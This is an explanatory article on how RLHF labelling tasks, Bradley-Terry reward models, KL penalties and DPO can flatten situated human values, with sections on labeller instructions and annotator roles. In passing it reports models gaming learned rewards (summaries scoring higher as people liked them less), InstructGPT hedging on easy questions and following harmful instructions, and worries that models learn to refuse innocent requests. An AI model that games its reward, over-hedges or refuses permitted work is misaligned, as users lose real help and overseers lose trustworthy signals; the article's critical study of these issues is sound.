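# How labelling tasks and single reward functions in RLHF can misrepresent human values

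## How does a labeller's choice become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People judge samples of the system's output, engineers fit a reward function to those judgements, and the system learns to produce output that scores well on that function. RLHF is best known for training large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It helped turn programs that only continue a text into assistants that follow instructions.

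The method became known through work on simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. About an hour of such answers was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement with no obvious reward formula. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. By 2022 OpenAI was applying it to almost every kind of instruction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting model, InstructGPT. People who compared outputs preferred those of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the older, 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

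Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers (the people they paid to judge outputs) and themselves. This is a narrower claim than alignment with "human values", which is how writers on the subject often describe RLHF. How much of anyone's values reaches the finished model depends heavily on the labelling task and the reward function. The labelling task covers everything a labeller sees: the instructions, the question, the response options, the interface and the outputs. The reward function normally returns a single number for each response, regardless of who is asking.

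### One comparison

Suppose a user asks a language model for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, the sort of request InstructGPT's users sent. The model produces two responses. Response A is a brisk list of practical steps. The first half of Response B expresses sympathy, and the rest offers gentler suggestions. A labeller reads both and picks A.

InstructGPT's labellers were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. To save time, each labeller ranked between four and nine responses at once, and software split the ranking into pairs. Four responses gave six comparisons, and nine gave 36. Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easier than scores. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that labellers struggled to give consistent, fine-grained numbers. Lambert adds in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that people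 can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

The dataset records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not the labeller's reason or the strength of the preference. Some interfaces collect more. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, which excluded the pair. Anthropic's early interface for Claude had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. But according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward. Because labelling is expensive, only one contractor labelled most of the InstructGPT comparisons, so there is usually no second opinion on the same pair. When Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement, their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

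### From choices to a reward function

The second stage uses these triples to train a reward model, a network that can score any response to any prompt. Engineers usually start from a copy of the language model and replace its final layer, which produces word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. This number is the scalar reward, written r(A) for response A.

Nobody observes r directly, so the engineers need an assumption that links it to the choices they did observe. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

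P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance of choosing A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 0.405, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.405)), or 60%. A gap of about 2.2 gives 90%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

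Fitting means adjusting the network until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and which the engineers average over the whole dataset. With a gap of 0.405 in A's favour, a labeller who picks A adds a loss of 0.51 and a labeller who picks B adds 0.92. Given 100 labels on this one pair, 60 of them for A, the average loss is smallest when the gap is exactly 0.405. With a single label the arithmetic is different: the loss on that pair would keep falling as the gap grew without limit. In a dataset like InstructGPT's, then, a moderate gap can come about only because the network has to fit many similar pairs at once, some of which went the other way.

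In the Bradley-Terry formula, only the differences between rewards for the same prompt affect the predicted choice. Adding ten to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no prediction, so the zero point is a convention (OpenAI set it so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero). The size of a gap reflects how predictable the choice is, not how much anyone cares about it. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) criticises Bradley-Terry for giving the probability of a preference but not its extent. For example, the fitted gap is very large if every labeller mildly prefers A, but only 0.405 if 60% of them prefer A passionately.

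The formula also implies that labellers almost never make mistakes when one response is far better than the other. Christiano and colleagues doubted this because tired or careless people err at some constant rate, so they assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. The loss that Ouyang and colleagues give does not include this adjustment.

OpenAI's reward model predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied its training data 72.4% of the time, nearly as often as the labellers agreed with one another (about 73%).

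### From reward to behaviour

The third stage trains the language model itself, now called the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely, without any labeller taking part. OpenAI ran this stage for InstructGPT on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores in place of judgements from its contractors, who had read none of the responses.

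Reward is only part of what the algorithm maximises. The full objective is

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over responses the policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the policy than under the starting model. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. The starting model is usually the same language model after an earlier round of training on example answers.

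The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the starting model. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the career example, if the starting model was equally likely to write A or B and β is 1, a reward gap of 0.405 makes A 1.5 times as likely as B. Of these two responses, A then appears 60% of the time, the same proportion as in the labels. With β at 0.1, the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so A appears 98% of the time even though only 60% of the labels favoured it.

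Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. These values are only loosely comparable with the worked example, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards and real training runs stop short of the optimum. Still, the developer chooses β, and the labellers' answers don't affect that choice.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. To test what happens when the penalty is too weak, they trained a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimising each more strongly than the last against the same reward model, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation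 improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the predicted reward kept rising but people liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. A reward model is therefore a usable guide only near its training data, regardless of whose preferences it was trained on.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the formula for the best policy can be solved for the reward, giving r = β × log(policy probability / starting probability) plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the extra term cancels. Developers can therefore put the policy's probabilities into the cross-entropy loss and train directly on the comparisons, which raises the relative probability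 of chosen responses over rejected ones without PPO or sampling new text. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, this worked at least as well as PPO with a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) simplifies the engineering but keeps the same assumptions about human choice, because it uses the same labels, links reward to choice through Bradley-Terry, and has one implicit reward for everybody.

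### Human labels in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use several cheaper training signals alongside human comparisons. For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer or run the tests. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer to check, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Some preference pairs can also be labelled without a person. For example, to teach a model to obey "respond in all lowercase", developers can sample one answer with that instruction and another without it, and label the first as chosen.

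AI feedback replaces the human labeller on matters of judgement. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the version Anthropic introduced, constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, a second language model reads some of them along with a prompt and two answers, and its probability of choosing each answer becomes the training label for a reward model. Human judgement enters earlier, through the principles, and the reward model is fitted much as it is with human labels. Rubrics, written criteria that a model applies to a response, are another option.

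It is hard to know what share of the labels used in current training comes from humans. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of the modern pipeline. He says a typical contract is worth about $500,000 and often forbids releasing the data. He also reports that Arena, which began as a public site for comparing chatbots, reached annualised revenue of roughly $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell comparison testing to businesses. That revenue shows demand for human preferences in evaluation, but it is little evidence about their use in training. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) both still start from the Bradley-Terry formula above.

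### Assumptions behind the method

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace RLHF's premises back through economics, philosophy and control theory. Their list opens with the claims that human preferences exist and that all of them can be quantified. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, set out a chain closer to the pipeline itself. Put in terms of the three stages, it comes to this:

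1. Labellers have preferences about the responses in front of them.
2. The labelling task captures those preferences.
3. One reward function can stand for all the labellers.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the chain holds reasonably well when labellers share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet these conditions, but they worry about judgements on contested values.

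The third assumption has some direct support. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted preferences with 72.4% accuracy for the labellers they were trained on and 69.6% for the held-out group. But all the labellers worked from OpenAI's instructions and had passed a screening that partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers, so this is a weak test of whether one function can serve people who differ. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the fitting procedure treats everyone's answers as noisy reports of a single true reward. If labellers want different things, it implicitly combines their preferences.

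The second assumption failed in one early experiment. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise, and it learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 98% of the sentences in its news summaries. Labellers still preferred those summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. The researchers suspected that some labellers were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The training worked as designed, but the labellers' idea of quality differed from the researchers'.

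Even careful labellers can misjudge a response, because the person who judges it is seldom the person who asked for it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labellers have to guess what the user meant from the prompt alone. The labeller who chose the brisk list of career advice may have pictured someone bored at work. If the prompt had mentioned that the user had recently been fired, the same labeller, with the same values, might have chosen the other response.

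## What are situated values, and how could RLHF flatten them?

In the career example, the labeller always values helpful advice, but which advice helps depends on the user's circumstances. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, call such values situated. How a person interprets a value, how she would fulfil it and how much weight she gives it all depend on who she is and what is happening around her. They argue that RLHF flattens much of this variation between people and situations, first when developers record judgements and again when they combine those judgements.

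Companies and governments already publish lists of values for AI, such as transparency, fairness and privacy. Almost anyone can endorse such a list, and Arzberger and colleagues cite research that found these lists had a negligible effect on software developers' decisions. Developers who agree that a loan-approval system should be fair still have most of the decisions about it left to make.

### From situated knowledge to situated values

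The idea comes from feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies how gender norms and gendered experience affect what people come to know. The field grew out of the observation that established ways of producing knowledge put women at a disadvantage. According to Arzberger and colleagues, Donna Haraway and Sandra Harding both rejected the ideal of a detached, objective knower. Haraway held that what people know, and how they can know it, depends on their position. Harding stressed that people on the margins of a society have insights that the dominant account leaves out. The paper takes its title from a remark by Haraway.

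Haraway and Harding were writing about knowledge, and the paper extends their idea to values with little argument. Even without that extension, their claim about knowledge matters for RLHF, because labellers judge answers to strangers' questions without knowing what those strangers know.

Arzberger and colleagues define a situation as a triad of user, AI system and context. The user brings internal factors, such as past experience and mood, and the context adds external ones, such as culture, religion, friends and economic status. The definition includes the AI system because its tone and interface affect how the user perceives the exchange. A situation is also specific to one point in time, since people's understanding of their values changes. This definition is broader than "context" in computer science, which usually means a fixed set of parameters.

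The definition is hard to use as it stands. The paper describes the factors as nearly infinite, so no form could record a whole situation, and a designer would have to pick a few. The paper suggests borrowing from psychologists' taxonomies of situations but doesn't say which factors matter most for judging a chatbot.

### Three ways in which values vary

People can share a value and interpret it differently. John Rawls held that a fair distribution leaves the worst-off as well off as possible. An Aristotelian principle requires treating like cases alike. According to Michael Walzer, each kind of good, such as health or work, has its own principle of just distribution. A system that follows one of these principles will sometimes violate another. People also disagree about what counts as hate speech. Some regard the sentence "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems" as scapegoating and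 therefore hateful, while others regard it as a legitimate political opinion.

Even people who interpret a value the same way may differ in their means of fulfilling it, which the paper calls the value's actualisation. Suppose two developers both want to protect the worst-off. The one who builds a loan-approval system should worry most about approving loans that people cannot repay, because debt deepens inequality. The one who builds a diagnostic system should worry most about missed illnesses, because they are hard to put right later. The paper's hate-speech example fits less well. It contrasts a racial slur with an innocuous-sounding remark that certain people don't belong in a community, which illustrates different forms of hatred more than different ways of fulfilling a value.

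Third, values vary in hierarchy, meaning their importance relative to one another. Two organisations can agree that a post is mildly hateful and still disagree about removing it because one gives more weight to freedom of speech. Arzberger and colleagues expect these rankings to differ between cultures and individuals and to change over time.

A single preference label can hide the labeller's reason for choosing it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a forum should delete the sentence about immigrants, and a labeller prefers the response that advises against deletion. She may think the sentence isn't hate speech, or that it is but free speech matters more, or that a public rebuttal would protect immigrants better than deletion would. Labellers with these different reasons would produce the same entry in the dataset, yet they could easily disagree about the next post if it contained a slur.

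The problem is harder if, as Arzberger and colleagues claim, people often cannot say what they value without help, and their values take concrete form only as a situation unfolds. If the second claim is right, even an ideal labelling exercise before release would miss something. This is why Arzberger and colleagues also criticise RLHF for not collecting users' values, or adapting to them, once a system is in use.

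### Five faults in the labelling task

The paper's diagnosis comes from checking RLHF against eight questions derived from its theory, such as how far a system captures the situation of the person giving feedback. It is a perspective paper and reports no experiment, so it can show where values might be lost but not how much is lost at each point.

The first fault is that the judgements are coarse. A ranking yields one measure of "goodness", much like a thumbs-up on YouTube. It can show what people like, but not how they interpret fairness or what they would trade for it. OpenAI collected more than rankings for InstructGPT. Its interface also asked labellers for a quality rating from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no answers on eleven other points, including whether an output expressed a moral judgement, but the company fitted the reward model to the rankings alone. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant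 with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic similarly discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. In both projects, some of the detail that labellers provided was not used to fit the reward model, so asking them finer questions would not have been enough.

Labellers also get no help putting their values into words. Researchers who study values use methods such as laddering, in which an interviewer keeps asking why an answer matters until the person reaches a basic value. These interviews are slow, and their results are hard to convert into training data. Labellers don't give reasons either, so developers cannot tell apart the three people in the forum example.

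Arzberger and colleagues most emphasize that the situation goes unrecorded. They draw on Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), who in *Distributional Preference Learning* define hidden context as any information that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. A labeller's mood, religion and reason for asking all count as hidden context.

The last of the five is quality control that assumes one right answer. Managers of labelling projects often plant "honeypot" questions with known answers to catch careless workers, or collect several labels for each item and infer the right one. On a question of values, someone who fails such a check may have been careful but disagree. This criticism applies fairly well to OpenAI's screening of labellers, which had a rough cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers. It doesn't apply to Anthropic's, because Bai and colleagues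 selected workers mainly for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement. They also tried having workers review one another's choices, and found that those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so a filter based on those scores would have counted against them.

### The stress-advice example

Arzberger and colleagues use an invented case to illustrate hidden context. A development team asks crowdworkers to choose the more helpful or relevant of two responses. One worker asks the model for advice on dealing with stress, and it gives one response with practical coping strategies and another with empathetic support and encouragement. Unknown to the team, the worker is under acute stress and wants emotional support, so she chooses the empathetic response. RLHF treats her choice as a preference for empathy over practical advice in all situations.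 The training data then favour empathetic responses, and people who need practical guidance get less of it.

The case closely resembles an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which a college-admissions chatbot learns to give less information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, because most of the students who supply feedback come from high-income families. In that example, the hidden context is a lasting fact about the labeller, and a different mix of labellers could change the result. But the stressed worker might choose the practical list a month later, so hiring a more varied group of labellers would not by itself solve her case.

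A reward model scores a response together with its prompt, so a labeller's choice about stress need not affect answers about tax forms. A single label also has little effect when the network has to fit thousands of others. "In all situations" is therefore too strong as a description of how RLHF works. The harm would come from many labellers choosing for similar unrecorded reasons on similar prompts.

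The worker could also have mentioned her distress. Anthropic's workers wrote their own messages, and according to the instructions that Bai and colleagues reproduce, someone who describes a difficult personal situation may need empathy, while someone who asks for something practical probably wants a concise response. When the message mentions the distress, the reward model receives it as input and can learn the distinction. The example therefore applies only to prompts that leave out relevant context, and it isn't clear how common those are. OpenAI's labellers marked about 8% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as ambiguous, but they could mark only the gaps they noticed, and a plain request for advice on stress looks clear.

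### Four faults in the reward model

Arzberger and colleagues (2024) object first to using a single reward function for everybody. They follow Casper, Davies and colleagues, whose *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that RLHF is typically formulated for one person, and that fitting one function to a varied group lets the majority win. As evidence that labellers differ, both papers cite agreement rates of 63% to 77%. Casper and colleagues note that this range combines agreement among labellers with agreement between labellers and researchers. The 63% is how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers, as Bai and colleagues state. Arzberger and colleagues drop the distinction, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the 63% as agreement among annotators.

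The top of the range, 77% agreement, comes from labellers whom OpenAI hired without a screening test. The screened group agreed slightly less often. Arzberger and colleagues expect agreement to fall as labellers become more diverse. That is plausible, but these figures don't test it, because both groups came from the same suppliers. The figures also don't separate differences in values from carelessness or close calls.

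The second objection is that reward models do not represent value hierarchies. Arzberger and colleagues concede that a sufficiently complex reward function could in theory accommodate the variety of values, but they argue that the feedback is too coarse to teach such a function. On this view, much of the problem lies in the feedback rather than in the use of a single number.

The stress example shows why. Suppose half the people who send the question are in acute distress, and 90% of them would choose the empathetic response, compared with 20% of the others. If the data doesn't record who is in distress, 55% of the labels favour the empathetic response, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward 0.2 higher than the practical one. If the starting model is equally likely to write either response and β is 0.1, the optimal policy writes the empathetic one 88% of the time, even for people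 who aren't in distress, 80% of whom would choose the practical one.

Now suppose that each prompt mentions the person's state. The same kind of function can then score empathy 2.2 higher than practical advice for people in distress, and practical advice 1.4 higher for everyone else. It still returns one number per response, but it now has the person's state as an input. Siththaranjan and colleagues write utility as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context. Standard training has to estimate a function of a alone from choices that depended on both a and z.

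A larger network cannot make up for the missing z. Casper and colleagues cite a 2016 proof that binary preferences cannot identify a mixture of reward functions without additional context. In the example, the labels on that pair would look the same whether the 55% split came from two groups with opposite preferences or from one group that was nearly indifferent.

The other two objections are opacity and weak generalisation. Developers cannot easily inspect which values a reward model has learned, and neural networks are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiment, reward kept rising while people liked the summaries less, which supports the second objection. Both problems would remain if every labeller had identical values, so they are general weaknesses of learned rewards. But they make flattening harder to detect, because a developer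 cannot look inside the model to check whether it has confused sympathy with helpfulness.

### Who does the labelling

Even a perfect labelling task records only the values of the people who complete it, and they may not be representative. Arzberger and colleagues therefore list recruitment separately from task design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on making the method more pluralistic, also separates selecting evaluators from guiding them and combining their answers. The two problems need different remedies, since recruiting a representative group would not fix a question that discards their reasons.

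The demographic figures in this debate need careful reading. Arzberger and colleagues (2024) write that Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals made up 50% of all OpenAI's crowdworkers, and that 50% were aged 25 to 34. OpenAI's own figures are 44% and 47%, from a voluntary survey that 19 of its roughly 40 contractors answered. Casper and colleagues had earlier written "roughly 50%" for both, but the 2024 paper omits "roughly". It also reports that 68% of Anthropic's crowdworkers were white. Bai and colleagues give that figure for 28 "select" workers, who regularly received high-priority tasks. Among 115 general workers, who mostly tried to provoke harmful output, the figure was 82%, which would have better supported the point about skewed recruitment.

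None of these surveys measured values, so they show who the evaluators were but not what the models learned from them. OpenAI's selection of people who agreed with its researchers is more direct evidence that judgements were filtered, and Casper and colleagues call it a clear selection effect. They class choosing representative evaluators as a tractable problem and the single reward function as a fundamental one. Even the tractable problem is not easy to solve. OpenAI said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, and instead asked applicants which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify.

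### Relativism and individual tailoring

Arzberger and colleagues argue that situated values still rest on a normative basis, so judgements about values can be mistaken even though interpretations, means and priorities all depend on the situation. Their example is act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one that creates the greatest happiness for the greatest number of sentient creatures. By that standard, a lender and a hospital can both be right to guard against different errors, because the errors that do the most damage differ between them.

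The answer works for means but poorly for interpretations. A utilitarian asks whether Rawls's rule or the like-cases rule produces more happiness and overrules the other when they conflict, so she does not accept them as equally good accounts of fairness for different people. Either some standard settles such disputes, in which case some people's views of fairness are wrong, or nothing settles them and the worry about relativism stands. The paper does not fully commit to either position, and its later reference to a "variety of truths" fits badly with the utilitarian example. Most of its criticism of RLHF holds either way, since a developer who wants to know whether a disagreement rests on an error also needs to know the reasons behind it.

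On tailoring, the paper argues that situations have much in common and that factors such as culture and location often identify groups with shared values, so it does not ask developers to treat every situation individually. Grouping keeps the number of cases manageable, but it conflicts with the paper's own warning that demographics alone are a poor guide to situated values. The worker under acute stress and a calm colleague could share the same age, gender, culture and city. Whether the groups are narrow enough depends on how much preferences vary within them, which a perspective paper cannot establish.

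The paper leaves open whether a deployed model should adapt to each user or follow principles that people with different values could all accept. In the later *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) give users a more active role, in which they notice and respond to misaligned values while using a system.

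## What do the instructions ask labellers to judge?

In the career example, the labeller chose between brisk advice and sympathy by guessing who was asking. Developers try to guide such choices with written instructions, which define words like "helpful", rank qualities that can conflict, and sometimes name a point of view for the labeller to take. Published instructions differ on all three, and OpenAI reversed its ranking within a single project.

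### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues reproduce part of the instructions that labellers used to evaluate the finished InstructGPT models. Under these instructions, a helpful output follows the user's intention and helps with the task. Examples include answering the question someone meant to ask, avoiding rambling, and not assuming that "football" means the American game. A truthful output is accurate and doesn't mislead. A harmless output causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or institutions that people depend on.

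Labellers usually had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness when these qualities conflicted. They could favour the more helpful output only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medicine, law or therapy. The instructions did not quantify "much" or "slightly" and told labellers to use their best judgement.

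OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the second order reflects what they really cared about. They didn't use it in training because the model would then have to refuse some requests. Which requests it should refuse depends on the application, and it might also learn to refuse innocent ones. InstructGPT therefore learned from a ranking that differed from its developers' priorities. In most cases it followed harmful instructions, and when prompted to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

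OpenAI also faced the problem of situated values when writing its questions. Early in the project, labellers marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. For example, toxic text could hurt someone talking to a chatbot but help an engineer train a toxicity filter. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Labellers could answer these because they assumed one context, regardless of how the output would actually be used.

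The labeller's point of view shifts as she follows these instructions. She first infers what the user wanted, then weighs the outputs according to OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's researchers used a shared chat room to answer questions about edge cases. For borderline cases, she should ask which output she would rather receive from a customer assistant. In the career example, a user who has just lost a job might want sympathy, the brisk list might better fit the rule against rambling, and the labeller herself might prefer either response.

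OpenAI told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and this may have led InstructGPT to hedge on easy questions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labellers rewarded hedging and the reward model learned to do the same, though they did not test this by changing the instruction.

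### Anthropic's two tasks

Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two separate tasks. In one, workers asked for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response.

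*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and collect data, notes that Anthropic's paper gives no guideline for ranking the two goals when they conflict. Splitting the tasks postponed that decision until the researchers combined the data. The three batches they describe contain about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. No labeller chose that ratio to reflect how much harm is acceptable in a helpful answer. However, Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were much less sensitive to the proportions of the two kinds of data.

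The expanded instructions for the helpfulness task were more directive than the paper's general description suggests. They told workers that the assistant should help as a friend or an expert would, never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. One of their worked examples was an assistant quoting an exact air fare from Dallas to Atlanta, which it cannot know. The instructions called this a "terrible response" that workers must never reward. A later message to regular workers suggested treating confident factual errors as harmful, so accuracy became part of both tasks.

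Labellers did not always follow this guidance. The instructions warned that the assistant often invented web addresses, but Bai and colleagues report that labellers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. The instructions are therefore poor evidence of what labellers rewarded.

In the helpfulness task, the worker judged answers to her own requests, so she did not have to guess what a stranger wanted. In red-teaming, she played an adversary and chose the more harmful response, which identified harm but did not show what she would have wanted instead. Reward models trained mainly on data from one task did much worse than chance at predicting choices in the other, meaning they often preferred the response that labellers had judged worse. The wording of the question cannot fully explain this result, because the two tasks also produced very different conversations.

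### Instructions from 2025 and 2026

Some newer projects ask labellers to speak only for themselves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India compared responses. The instructions told them to follow their own opinions instead of an external rubric, and to talk to the model about something related to their values. With no rubric, each participant decided how to weigh accuracy against tone or caution.

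*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) gives workers somebody else's priorities as numbers, which they must use to settle conflicts between helpfulness and verbosity. The vector (0.7071, 0.7071), for example, weights the two equally. Helpfulness means answering directly and correctly, staying on topic and giving useful information, while verbosity means how appropriate the length is. The researchers paid one cent per comparison and took the majority answer of three workers. They used the answers to evaluate their method, so the study illustrates how labellers can represent a user but isn't evidence of how companies train models.

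*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) asks labellers to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words but tells them to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that...". In the first sentence, they must follow a template to state which response is better and by how much. These rules make the explanations uniform but turn one person's view into an impersonal statement about the response.

Language models that label data in place of people now receive similar instructions. A prompt in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) instructs the model to choose the more harmless response, and to consider helpfulness only if the two are equally harmless. Under the same prompt, a harmless response should prioritise empathy and respect. In the career example, the model could therefore choose the sympathetic response without considering whether its advice is any good. OpenAI's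 evaluation rule would have allowed a large gain in helpfulness to outweigh a slight loss elsewhere.

### Extension, evidence or authority

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labellers, each of which gives a different reason why their answers should count. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. They can supply evidence, either about a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the public.

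The roles have different consequences when labellers and designers disagree. If labellers serve as an extension of the designers' own judgement, the designers can overrule an answer they think is wrong. If labellers provide evidence, the answer gives the designers a reason to reconsider what they believe. If labellers have authority, the designers have a reason to act on the answer even if they remain unconvinced. Coyne doubts that any single labeller has such authority, but he thinks a group could acquire it, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if its members were a random or representative sample and the designers agreed to be bound by its decisions. He adds that the group's discretion need not be unlimited, citing *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* by Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025).

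| Role of the labellers | Whom to recruit | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' answers or with other labellers | Usually one verdict |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Compare with other labellers | Usually one verdict |
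| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Avoid both comparisons | Keep the share on each side |
| Decide with authority | A random, representative sample | Avoid both comparisons | Use a rule that is fair to those who lose |

Suppose 60 of 100 labellers say that one joke is more offensive than another. If the designers want to know a fact, or to reproduce their own judgement, they can reasonably treat the other 40 answers as mistakes and record a single verdict. If they want to know a community's standards, they need to record the 60% figure. If the labellers have authority to decide, majority rule is the usual starting point, but its fairness depends partly on whether the other 40 have a chance of winning other votes. High agreement is reassuring only when there is one standard to agree on. In a sample meant to represent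 people who differ, it could mean that the recruiters left some of them out.

Coyne classes OpenAI's InstructGPT as extension, because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened labellers for agreement. He classes Anthropic's project as evidence, because it left the terms open to interpretation and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. He also accuses both projects of undermining their own approach. OpenAI's screening question about sensitive speech looks like a search for knowledge that the designers lacked. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers, which brought the company's own judgement back into the labelling.

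The charge against OpenAI is weaker than Coyne suggests, because the question about sensitive speech fits an exception he allows. He accepts that designers may want to track what a community thinks, and says they should then recruit people who know that community.

Coyne's complaint about vague instructions is stronger. A labeller who must check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could apply company policy, her own standards or those of her community. Coyne suggests that labellers choosing different standards may partly explain the low agreement in many projects. The 19 labellers who answered OpenAI's survey all agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but labellers can find the same instructions clear and still interpret them differently. Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions affect labellers' approach to the task.

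He also worries about responsibility. A company can say that its labellers decided what counts as harmful, even though it selected them, corrected them and could overrule them. The company then appears to share the blame for harmful outputs while keeping most of the control.

Coyne recommends choosing the labellers' role for each kind of question. Designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, while judging a medicine dose calls for evidence, and judging offensiveness calls for evidence about a community's standards. He would let a representative group decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The election result is a fact, but he argues that refusing to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

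### Applying a rule or giving a view

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) sort alignment data by whether the labelling task is prescriptive or descriptive, a distinction Röttger and colleagues had drawn for other subjective labelling work. Labellers apply the developer's rule in a prescriptive task and give their own view in a descriptive one. Given the sentence "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems", labellers in a prescriptive task might judge whether it breaks a platform's written policy, while those in a descriptive task might say whether they find it hateful.

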